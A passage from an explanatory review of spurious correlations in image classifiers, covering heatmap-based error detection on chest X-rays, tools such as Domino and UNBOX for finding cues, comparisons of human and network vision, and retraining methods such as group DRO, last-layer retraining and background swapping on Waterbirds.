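Heatmaps and concept activation could detect the cue when it was known and visible, but they worked less well for the blurred background. When the cue was unknown, none of the methods reliably distinguished faulty classifiers from normal ones. Heatmaps also tended to raise false alarms by highlighting a tag the classifier did not use.

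The researchers then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues, but not the other. None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect the fault. Only concept activation helped the informed group, and only for visible cues.

Explanations did help students notice the snow in the LIME experiment, but nearly half of them had already suspected it and all of them saw pictures that contained it, so their situation was closer to that of the group that knew what to look for.

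Whether explantion tools can detect unknown spurious cues is not fully settled. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task, and according to its subtitle, some "may be effective".

### Heatmaps as a warning at a new hospital

Heatmaps might still warn a doctor that a particular prediction is wrong, even if they can't reveal what a classifier has learned. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on 303,768 decisions per model, each a yes or no for one finding on one X-ray, such as fluid around the lungs. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH chest X-rays, then tested them on other NIH patients and on patients at Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. About 86% of the decisions came from NIH, so the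 results for new hospitals rest on 41,760.

On 520 findings at Stanford, the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. When other radiologists marked one point for each finding, the point was inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

A heatmap might still help identify wrong predictions if it were less concentrated in the chest in those cases. To measure this, the researchers divided the share of the heatmap inside the chest by the chest's share of the image. If 80% of the heatmap falls in a chest region that covers half the image, the value is 1.6. For the convolutional network, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both correct and incorrect alarms.

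The table gives the AUROC for telling the convolutional network's correct alarms from its false ones. Confidence here means how far the network's output was from the threshold between "yes" and "no".

| Site | Heatmap concentration | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

To test whether the heatmap adds information beyond the model's confidence, the researchers fitted an error detector on NIH patients with and without the heatmap measure. The confidence intervals rule out an improvement above 0.011 for either model at any site. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, adding the heatmap measure made the detector worse by 0.023. More concentrated heatmaps went with slightly more errors at NIH after accounting for confidence, but with fewer in Hanoi, so the detector fitted at NIH adjusted for them in the wrong direction there.

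The reversal may be due more to the patients than to the network. When each finding was considered separately, the heatmap measure was close to chance at both NIH and Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the change came from differences in which findings the network reported and how often each was wrong. The NIH labels were also less reliable, because software had extracted them from written reports.

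For this type of convolutional network, before the method discards negative values, the heatmap adds up to the network's score for the finding, apart from a constant and a scale factor. The heatmap therefore shows which regions contributed to the score, but it is not independent evidence that the score is right. A confident false alarm also has a high score, and the regions that contribute to it are usually in the chest too, so a heatmap concentrated there does not rule out an error.

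The study tested only one way to summarise a heatmap. That method would have counted a heatmap that highlighted the wrong lung as normal, though a radiologist might have noticed the error. The study also did not test how doctors would use the heatmaps. In a further analysis with labelled patients from the new hospitals, the heatmap measure helped to detect some missed findings, with an improvement of 0.024 to 0.052, but did not help to identify false alarms. The researchers think hospitals would do better to use such labelled cases to adjust the network's thresholds.

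### A good ranking with a useless threshold

The same study shows why the thresholds need attention. The convolutional network's average AUROC over eight findings fell slightly, from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford, but its sensitivity for edema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 0.424 to 0.008. Of the 121 Stanford X-rays with edema, the network detected about one, and the transformer detected none.

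This happened even though the convolutional network's AUROC for edema at Stanford was 0.83. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who score above a threshold, so unlike AUROC, it depends on which threshold is used. If every patient with edema scores between 0.3 and 0.4 and every other patient scores below 0.2, the AUROC is 1, but the sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 is zero.

Sensitivity for other findings changed by different amounts and in different directions. The convolutional network's fell from 0.409 to 0.136 for an enlarged heart, while the transformer's rose from 0.495 to 0.700 for collapsed lung tissue. A hospital needs a labeled local sample to set each threshold, because moving them all by the same amount can't correct for these changes.

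A threshold failure like this is serious, although it does not prove that a network uses a shortcut. An external test can miss the failure if the researchers report only AUROC.

### Grouping a classifier's mistakes

A program can group similar pictures and find the groups on which a classifier often fails, as in the study of chest drains, instead of explaining one prediction at a time. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that also describes the groups in words.

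Domino needs labelled pictures and the classifier's predictions for them, but no access to the classifier's internals. A separate vision-language model turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures with similar content have similar numbers. A clustering program then groups the pictures using these numbers, the true labels and the predictions, so pictures in the same group tend to look alike and lead the classifier to make the same kind of mistake. The vision-language model can also turn text into numbers of the same kind, which lets Domino describe each group with the phrase that fits it best.

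The researchers tested Domino on failures they already knew about. They created 1,235 test cases from everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, the classifier did badly on one group because the group was rare, had unreliable labels or lacked a feature that usually went with the label. Domino correctly identified the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It produced the group's exact name in 35% of cases.

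A classifier trained on real data may also fail on groups that the researchers don't know about, and Domino could find one of those instead of the known group. For some test cases, the researchers therefore simulated a classifier whose other errors were random. Domino still missed most of the known groups, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a classifier has no such failures.

Domino also needs pictures that the classifier gets wrong. If every picture of a feeder in the test set also shows a hummingbird, Domino has no cases of a feeder alone being mistaken for a hummingbird to group.

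### Generating pictures to find a cue

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating new pictures. The method needs only the probabilities that a classifier returns, so an outsider could use it on a commercial system. It starts with a vague description, such as "a picture of a random object". An image generator draws it, and the classifier returns a probability for the label being investigated. Based on whether the probability is rising or falling, a language model suggests how to change the description, and a second step rewrites it. The program repeats this up to 1,000 times. It also tests individual words from the best descriptions by generating a picture from each word alone. It then lists the words whose pictures most increase the probability of the label.

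The method showed that water, waves and sea animals often led a convolutional network to predict "snorkel". For "space bar", a vision transformer responded to scenes of typing whether or not the key was visible.

The researchers tested the method on 30 ImageNet labels. The words it found had a semantic similarity score of 0.64 with the true label name for the convolutional network and 0.49 for the transformer, compared with 0.03 for random words. A low score could mean either that the search failed or that it found a cue unrelated to the label's meaning.

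Waterbirds is a better test because the cue is known. The search found "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. The researchers used such words to sort the training pictures by background, then retrained the classifier to do well on every group. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% under ordinary training and 89.9% with the true group labels. The words were therefore almost as useful as labels made by people, although using them this way requires the training data.

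A word on the list is not proof of a serious error, because in ordinary searches the program counts a description as successful once the label's probability reaches 1%. The generator may also add unrequested things, such as a swimmer with a snorkel in a picture of water. The method works poorly for cues that are hard to put into words. It often failed on "howler monkey", where the classifier may rely on the texture of dense leaves. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a full search for one label can take more than four hours.

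### Reading concepts from inside a network

Developers with access to the network itself can look for cues in its internal connections. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) do this for vision transformers by training a second network to reproduce part of the transformer's calculations while using only a few features at a time. This restriction encourages features that a person can recognise, such as wheels or fur. The second network's weights then indicate how strongly each feature influences the others, which gives a map of connected concepts that the researchers call a concept circuit.

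To find spurious cues, the program looks for concepts that are strongly connected to a label but rarely appear with it. It measures how often they appear together in pictures from three collections, so that the result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one collection. For a transformer trained on ImageNet, it found graffiti for "freight car" and feeders for "hummingbird", the same cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had reported. These are two selected examples, so they don't show how many of the program's other suggestions are correct.

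The rule could also miss the most obvious shortcuts. If nearly every available photograph of a wolf contains snow, the program may classify snow as a genuine feature of the animal.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the concepts matter by replacing the ten most important ones for each label with their average values. On 50 ImageNet labels, a CLIP model's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. Replacing random concepts did not lower accuracy. This test is much better evidence than a map alone because it shows that changing the concepts changes the model's answers.

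In a similar test on Waterbirds, the researchers removed the features that were active for only one type of background. Accuracy rose from 48% to 71% for waterbirds on land and fell from 98% to 95% for landbirds on land. But the researchers had to sort the pictures by background first, so this tests whether the method can remove a known cue. They acknowledge that the overall maps don't fully capture cause and effect, and a person still has to interpret each concept.

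### Associations in image search

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for unexpected associations in vision-language models that rank pictures for a search. The method needs a search term and a collection of relevant pictures, but no labels. One program writes a caption for each picture, and another extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions and merges words with the same meaning. The model under test then ranks the pictures by how well they fit the search term. For each description $e$, the method calculates

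$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e),$$

where $p_{\text{top}}(e)$ is its share among the highest-ranked pictures and $p_{\text{all}}(e)$ its share in the whole collection. The output is a list of descriptions that are unusually common or rare at the top. In a collection of faces, for example, one model ranked smiling people higher for the word "good".

Parent and colleagues show that caption errors need not reverse the result. Suppose the captioning program mentions a smile in 80% of pictures that have one and in 10% of pictures that don't. If smiles are 20 percentage points more common among the top pictures than among the rest, the measured difference will be (0.8 − 0.1) × 20 = 14 points on average, which is too small but in the right direction. This assumes that the program makes errors at the same rates in both groups.

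To test the descriptions, the researchers used 16 of them to predict which pictures a model would rank in the top 5% for a search term, with an average AUROC of 0.93 over four datasets. They also repeated one search on a second collection of faces, where 14 of the 15 comparable associations had the same direction as before. The Waterbirds test is less informative because extracting frequent words such as "water" and "forest" mainly shows that the captions mentioned the backgrounds.

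Photographs of smiling people may also be brighter or more professional, and the model could be responding to those qualities, so these results don't show that a smile itself raises a picture's rank. The researchers also say that their method can't determine whether an association is harmful.

### From a suspected cue to a proven one

A difference in results between two groups of pictures can suggest the wrong cue. In the horse study, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared how many horses the two classifiers found in photographs with and without riding hurdles. Both did better with hurdles, which suggested that both relied on them, but only the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the hurdles. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. It may have done better because photographs with hurdles often show a horse from the front in the middle of a jump.

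Here, the heatmaps gave a better explanation than the comparison between groups, but they don't prove it. Researchers could test it directly by erasing the hurdle and leaving the horse in mid-jump, as long as they also checked that the editing itself did not change the model's answer. To estimate how often the cue matters, they would need to repeat this on many photographs, as the spurious score does for a tag.

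## Comparisons with human viewers

Someone reading about one of these failures already knows the right answer and can study the picture for as long as they like, so they can't easily judge the common claim that no human would make the same mistake. The expert panel of Vasudevan and colleagues, who judged about 40% of one model's mistakes to be obviously wrong, were also reviewing answers rather than naming unfamiliar pictures. A fairer test shows people and networks the same images under similar conditions and counts the mistakes of both.

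### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested people and convolutional networks on images in which shape and texture indicated different objects. The best-known example is the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with about 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

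In earlier work, networks that could use only small patches of a picture still did well on ImageNet. This cast doubt on many researchers' assumption that networks recognise objects mainly by their overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that a network could, in principle, recognise ImageNet objects from texture alone.

Unlike a background cue such as snow, skin texture is part of an elephant, so it isn't a spurious correlate. But a network that depends on it may fail on a statue or line drawing of an elephant, which a person would recognise easily.

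The figures of 96% and 22% measure shape bias, which is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. This measure excludes answers that match neither. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), five leading networks viewed pictures that had an object's outline but no shading. They identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. Their shape bias was therefore 35 / (35 + 27), or 56%, although they identified the shape in only about a third of the trials.

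People in the same study identified the shape in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. The researchers told people which clue to use but gave the networks no such instruction. The instruction can't explain the whole gap, because even if every answer that matched either clue counted as correct, the networks would score only 61%, compared with people's 87% for shape alone.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) challenges the original conclusion. Images with conflicting cues show which cue a network follows, but not how much it relies on either. The study instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing.

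A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was smoothed away, and 83% when images were cut into a three-by-three grid and shuffled, which disrupts the overall shape. The network therefore depended about equally on texture and overall shape. Shuffling a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, reduced accuracy the most for both networks and people, but people still kept 76% of theirs.

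These percentages depend on how thoroughly each edit removes its target. Smoothing may leave some texture behind, and shuffling 36 small pieces destroys more than local shape. The study is still good evidence against the idea that networks rely almost entirely on texture, but it does not contradict the finding that people are better than networks at recognising objects from shape alone.

### Silhouettes and broken outlines

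In a much larger study in the journal *iScience*, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, as Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories in several ways. Some became black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its details but removed the large outline.

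People did better than all the networks when only the silhouette was available. None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, but this is less informative, because a network could fail to match that pattern simply by being better than people at recognising fur.

According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mensch besser als KI* (2026), one of the mistakes was to label cats "crossword puzzle". That is one of ImageNet's labels, and a classifier with a fixed list has to choose from it, even when the result sounds like an error no person would make. The label would also be less absurd if the picture was one of those filled with small cats, since it would have looked like a grid.

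Black silhouettes are rare in collections of photographs, but people see them from childhood in signs, cartoons and shadows. The networks' poor results therefore show that they had not learned to recognise objects from outlines alone. These results don't show what the networks rely on in an ordinary photograph, where outline, texture and background are all available.

In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (2026), Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on broken outlines of objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports that people recognised many of the objects from only a few fragments, while most of the networks did little better than guessing. Networks trained on about five billion images came much closer to people, so the gap seems to depend at least partly on the amount of training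 data.

### Do people and networks fail on the same images?

Two observers can be equally accurate and still make mistakes on completely different pictures. Error consistency measures whether they fail on the same ones more often than their accuracies alone would predict. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on a share of the pictures equal to

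$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share on which this actually happens, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose a person and a network each label 90 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the expected share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Whether the actual share is higher or lower depends on how many of their ten mistakes are on the same pictures.

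| Pictures both get wrong | Pictures both get right or both get wrong | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 82 | 0 |
| 4 | 88 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 |

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) reviewed comparisons between deep networks and human viewers in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* People's mistakes agree much more with other people's than with networks', even when their accuracies are similar. They conclude that networks are promising but not yet adequate models of human object recognition.

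Low error consistency can also result from a difference in accuracy. If a network is 95% accurate and a person 80%, chance alone would make them agree, by both being right or both being wrong, on 77% of the pictures. Even if the person fails on every picture that the network gets wrong, they agree on only 85%, so error consistency can't exceed 0.35. A high value can mislead too, because blurred pictures and wrong labels lead both people and networks to make mistakes, whatever strategy they use.

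The formula also treats all wrong answers as the same. If a person labels a cat "fox" and a network labels it "crossword puzzle", this counts as agreement. To test whether people would make a particular mistake, researchers need to compare the actual answers.

### Newer and larger models

Larger networks have narrowed several of these gaps, particularly on blurred, noisy and otherwise distorted pictures. Changing the training images can also increase shape bias. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on images that imitated the development of human eyesight. One version reached a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65.0%, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary network. Another reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. Children aged four to six have a shape bias of about 0.88.

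Researchers at the University of Auckland gave clinical vision tests to versions of three vision-language models, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The systems were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing line lengths or unfamiliar shapes (University of Auckland, *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study*, 2026). A person would find these comparisons easier than many of the object-recognition tasks the systems can do.

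Companies have released stronger models since that February announcement. But in Luo and colleagues' October 2026 study of missing parts, nine current models still did far worse than human annotators on edited pictures. High accuracy on ordinary objects is therefore still a poor predictor of whether a model can do another visual task that people find easy.

### People use context too

People also use the scene to recognise objects. Davenport and Potter (2004), in *Scene Consistency in Object and Background Perception*, briefly showed people photographs of objects that either fitted their background or didn't, such as a football player on a playing field or in a cathedral. People named both the objects and the backgrounds more accurately when the two fitted together.

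So a mistake about an object in an unusual place is not by itself evidence that a classifier uses a different strategy from people. The effect in people was strongest when they had only a glimpse, and someone with more time would nearly always recognise the football player. A classifier doesn't improve with more time on the same picture. The background-swapping results described earlier show that networks use context, but showing that they use it more than people do would require testing people on the same pictures.

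Context can even lead people to miss something that networks find. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* (2017), Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues asked people to search for objects such as a toothbrush. People often missed a target that was far too large for the scene, even when they looked straight at it, a problem the networks didn't have. However, the networks mistook other objects for the target when they had the right shape but an implausible size. People's sense of scale helped them avoid this error.

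Networks also beat most people at telling apart similar things, such as breeds of dog. In 2014 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy studied ImageNet's labels and then classified 1,500 of its test photographs, with five guesses for each. His guesses missed the right label for 5.1% of the photographs, and networks had a lower error rate by 2015. In more than a third of his mistakes, he confused similar things. Few people could name all 120 or so of ImageNet's dog breeds without studying them first, so many human mistakes on ImageNet come from not knowing the labels rather than from poor eyesight.

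### Right answers that don't depend on the picture

Comparing a model's mistakes with people's can't reveal when the model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. In an extreme case, a vision-language model can answer a question about a picture without using the picture. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour in *Mirage Probes*, using three sets of questions that covered medical scans, many college subjects and expert medical reasoning.

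They asked each question with and without its picture. If the model gave the same answer in similar words, they called the answer "mirage-like". If the model said it couldn't answer when the picture was missing, they counted its answer with the picture as genuinely based on the picture. These labels are approximate, because a model might guess, without seeing an X-ray, that it shows no pneumonia, then examine the X-ray and correctly reach the same conclusion.

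The researchers then used GPT-5-mini to judge whether a person would need the picture to answer each question. They also measured how much the wording of a question helped the model find the right answer $a^*$:

$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid \text{question}) - \log p(a^* \mid \text{“What is the answer?”}).$$

PHI stands for Prior Harnessing Index. The model receives no picture in either case. With natural logarithms, a value of 1.2 means the question makes the right answer about 3.3 times as probable, and a negative value means the question makes it less probable. The last column below covers the smaller of the two models in the main results.

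| Questions | Mirage-like cases judged to need the picture | Average PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical scans (VQA-RAD) | 2,909 of 2,969 (98%) | −0.41 |
| College subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 1,139 of 1,975 (58%) | 1.20 |
| Expert medicine (MedXpertQA) | 2,413 of 4,812 (50%) | 0.30 |

Models gave the same answer with or without the picture to many questions that seem to need one. But when a model declined to answer without the picture, GPT-5-mini nearly always judged that a person would need it too.

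Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that models do not use pictures for the same things people need them for. But no people made these judgments, so the study does not directly compare models with human viewers. The study would be more convincing if people had tried to answer the questions without the pictures.

The researchers also tested whether they could detect mirage-like answers from the models' internal calculations when the picture was present. On the questions about medical scans, a simple linear classifier was right 75% of the time for the smaller model and 72% for the larger one, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the answers scored 62% and 59%. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes answer from the text alone and sometimes form something like a false image of the missing picture. They present this as a hypothesis, because they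 did not change the internal calculations to see whether the answers changed.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Researchers need only a reliable label to call a system's answer wrong. They also need to show people the same picture, with comparable time and instructions, and record their answers before claiming that people would rarely make the same mistake. Mistakes that people rarely make are not always more harmful than others, but a person checking the system's work may be less likely to expect them.

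A right answer based on a cue that people would reject is harder to find, because neither accuracy nor error consistency counts it as a failure. Most people would correctly label a tagged horse photograph from the study by Lapuschkin and colleagues, and the classifier that relied on the tag might too. Editing the tag, as that study did, can reveal that only the classifier depends on it.

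## Retraining experiments: can the reliance be removed?

If ordinary training leads a classifier to rely on a cue, different training should reduce that reliance. Xiao and colleagues reduced a network's reliance on backgrounds by training it on images with random ones. Other researchers have changed the training objective, the network's last layer, the training images or the internal features. Each change targets one suspected cause of the reliance, so its success or failure is also evidence about that cause.

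### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training images, so large groups count for more than small ones. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss in group $g$ for a network with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_g$ is the group's share of the images, the two goals are

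$$\text{ordinary: } \min_\theta \sum_g \pi_g L_g(\theta), \qquad \text{group DRO: } \min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

Suppose one classifier has a loss of 0.05 on the 95% of images that fit the cue and 2 on the rest, while another has a loss of 0.3 on both groups. Ordinary training favors the first because its average loss is lower, at about 0.15. Group DRO minimizes the worst group's loss, so it favors the second, because 0.3 is less than 2.

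Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight that changes during training. At each step, a program does the following:

1. It picks a training picture and calculates its loss.
2. It raises the weight of that picture's group, by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss.
3. It rescales the weights of all the groups so that they add up to one.
4. It adjusts the network in proportion to the weight of the picture's group.

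With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on the celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour. The network fitted almost every training picture, so the loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had little left to reduce. When a strong penalty on large weights prevented such a close fit, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with ordinary training.

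For small groups, accuracy was still much lower on test pictures than on training pictures. To account for this, the researchers added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

After a wider search for settings, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. Training on pictures drawn equally often from each group reached 88.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from balancing the groups, which supports the view that imbalance in the training data causes much of the reliance on backgrounds. Both methods require a background label for every training picture.

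### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network combines the features from earlier layers into a score for each label. A network may rely on the background because it never learned useful features of the object, or because the last layer gives those features too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested which explanation is correct.

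Researchers trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with a logistic regression fitted to pictures with equal numbers from each group. The pictures came from the validation set, a separate set that developers normally use to choose settings. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The earlier layers had not changed, so they must already have contained enough information about the birds to reach the higher accuracy.

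In a stricter test, every training picture showed a bird against its usual background. The resulting network scored only 38.4% in the worst group of the ordinary test set. When plain grey replaced the test backgrounds, the same network scored 94%.

These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so some of the bird features probably came from there. The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit above another picture. When the digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was zero, but a new last layer could still tell coats from dresses in the lower half. It could tell cars from trucks reliably only if at least 1% of the training images broke the link between digit and label.

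A network can learn an object feature even when its answers depend almost entirely on a simpler cue, but a strong enough cue can also prevent it from learning the object well. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes lose useful information before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests by fitting a new classifier to features from all the layers.

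Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit with texture. They retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures whose original textures had been replaced by those of paintings. The network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, while a network trained entirely on such pictures reached 81.4%.

### Swapping backgrounds in the training pictures

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both need some pictures that break the link between cue and label. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, create such pictures instead:

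1. A person marks the squares of a 16-by-16 grid that contain part of the bird. For Waterbirds, one annotator did this for 287 training pictures in just over four hours.
2. A detection network learns from these examples and separates the bird from the background in every training picture.
3. An image generator fills the hole that the bird leaves in each background.
4. During training, a program rotates, moves or resizes each bird and pastes it onto a background taken from a picture with a randomly chosen label.

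The last step removes most of the correlation without anyone labelling the backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 93.0%. When the researchers removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training set, ordinary training scored 33.4% and background swapping scored 92.2%. Group DRO scored 27.6% and last-layer retraining 15.1%, because neither had any images of those combinations to learn from.

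The quality of the filled-in backgrounds mattered little. Filling the hole with the average colour of the remaining background made the result only about two percentage points worse. Marking too little of the bird did much more harm than marking too much.

Average accuracy rose too, whereas Xiao and colleagues' network became less accurate on unedited photographs. One likely reason is that the Waterbirds test pictures were also made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, with half the birds on the background unusual for their type. The result therefore doesn't show that background swapping can be used without reducing accuracy on ordinary photographs.

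### Separating the cue inside the network

Background swapping can't remove a cue such as a patient's sex, which affects the whole X-ray. Müller and Berens tested feature disentanglement, which tries to keep the cue and the diagnosis in separate parts of the network's internal features. One part, $z_1$, predicts the diagnosis and the other, $z_2$, predicts the cue. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,D(z_1, z_2),$$

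where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the average loss on the two predictions, $D$ measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other, and $\lambda$ sets how much that dependence counts. One choice for $D$ is distance correlation. It is high if pairs of images that are far apart in $z_1$ also tend to be far apart in $z_2$, and zero only if the two parts are independent.

In the chest X-ray experiment, the cue was the patient's sex. The table shows the AUROC on a test set that reversed the link between sex and diagnosis, and how accurately a simple classifier could recover sex from $z_1$. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

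| Training | AUROC with the link reversed | Sex recovered from the diagnosis features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 85% |
| Repeating images from rare groups | 0.84 | 67% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% |
| Both | 0.85 | 54% |

Repeating the rare images produced almost all of the improvement, even though the features still contained a good deal of information about sex. Stopping a cue from affecting the diagnosis is therefore not the same as removing it from the features. On eye scans with an artificial noise pattern as the cue, combining both methods worked better than repeating images alone. With the link between cue and diagnosis reversed, the AUROC was 0.74 for ordinary training, 0.90 with repeated images and 0.98 with both methods.

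Using an estimate of mutual information as the measure of dependence instead gave 0.85 on the X-rays without repeated images, but training took 52 minutes rather than three. All these methods need a label for the cue on every training image.

### Unlearning associations in vision-language models

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to remove associations that a model has already learned. In the most successful version, a language model suggests things that often accompany an object, and a detection program looks for them in each picture. The researchers then select a "retain" set of pictures that show the object with little of its usual context and a "forget" set of pictures that show the context without the object.

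Further training teaches the model to answer "yes" when asked whether the object is present in a "retain" picture, and makes that answer less likely for a "forget" picture. If $p$ is the current probability of "yes" and $p_0$ the probability before unlearning, the penalty for a "forget" picture is proportional to

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta = 1$, the penalty starts at 1.39 and falls to 0.19 once "yes" is a tenth as likely as before. It can't fall much further, so continued training changes the model less, which lowers the risk of damaging its other abilities.

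Unlearning raised the worst-group accuracy of a version of CLIP on Waterbirds from 44.9% to 79.6%, with no loss of average accuracy. Ordinary further training on data prepared for the study raised worst-group accuracy to 77.1%, but average accuracy fell to 81.3%. The choice of training pictures may therefore explain most of the improvement in the worst group, while unlearning mainly prevented the drop in average accuracy.

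The researchers also tested three larger models that answer questions about pictures, including Qwen3.5-9B. On new pictures from their own collection, worst-group accuracy rose from 32–48% to 59–63%. That is still poor for yes-or-no questions, where guessing would be right half the time.

An instruction can also help without any training. When Roder and Schweighofer told a Qwen3-VL model to ignore the background, it scored 70.6% in the worst Waterbirds group, much higher than without the instruction.

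### Training without group labels

Most of these methods require a developer to know the cue. Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, used no group labels for training. They made small changes to each picture until a classifier gave it a randomly chosen target label, allowing only changes that were plausible for that label. They then trained a network on the altered pictures with the target labels, even when those were wrong for the original bird. Because the targets were random, the original background no longer predicted the label. The method beat ordinary training on the worst group in Waterbirds, but the researchers don't claim the same for a second collection, of large and small dogs.

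Gourabathina and colleagues start with an ordinary network and find held-out training pictures for which it gives the correct label a low probability. They identify the few directions in the network's features along which these pictures vary most, and adjust the last layer only in those directions. The method fails if the network never learned the relevant features, and mislabelled pictures can distort the adjustment.

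The table compares the main results on Waterbirds. The figures from 2019 and 2022 are historical.

| Method | Source | Average accuracy, before and after | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Extra information for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, 2019 (historical) | Sagawa and colleagues | 97.0% → 93.5% | 63.7% → 91.4% | Group labels for all training pictures |
| New last layer, 2022 (historical) | Kirichenko and colleagues | 98.1% → 94.2% | 74.9% → 92.9% | Group labels for validation pictures |
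| Altered pictures, 2025 | Sadiku and colleagues | 87.6% → 86.5% | 65.0% → 76.1% | None |
| Background swapping, 2026 | Roder and Schweighofer | 93.6% → 95.0% | 74.9% → 93.0% | Bird marked in 287 pictures |
| Background swapping with no exceptions in training, 2026 | Roder and Schweighofer | 68.4% → 95.1% | 33.4% → 92.2% | Bird marked in 287 pictures |
| Unlearning in CLIP, 2026 | *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* | 90.8% → 90.9% | 44.9% → 79.6% | Pictures sorted by object and context |
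| Limited last-layer correction, 2026 | Gourabathina and colleagues | 84.1% → 93.7% | 69.1% → 90.1% | None |

The averages are not comparable across all rows. The two historical studies weight each group by its share of the training set, while Roder and Schweighofer use plain accuracy on the test set. Müller and Berens report neither average nor worst-group accuracy for their X-rays. With repeated images and distance correlation, the AUROC on the ordinary test set rose from 0.79 to 0.88.

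### Choosing settings without knowing the groups

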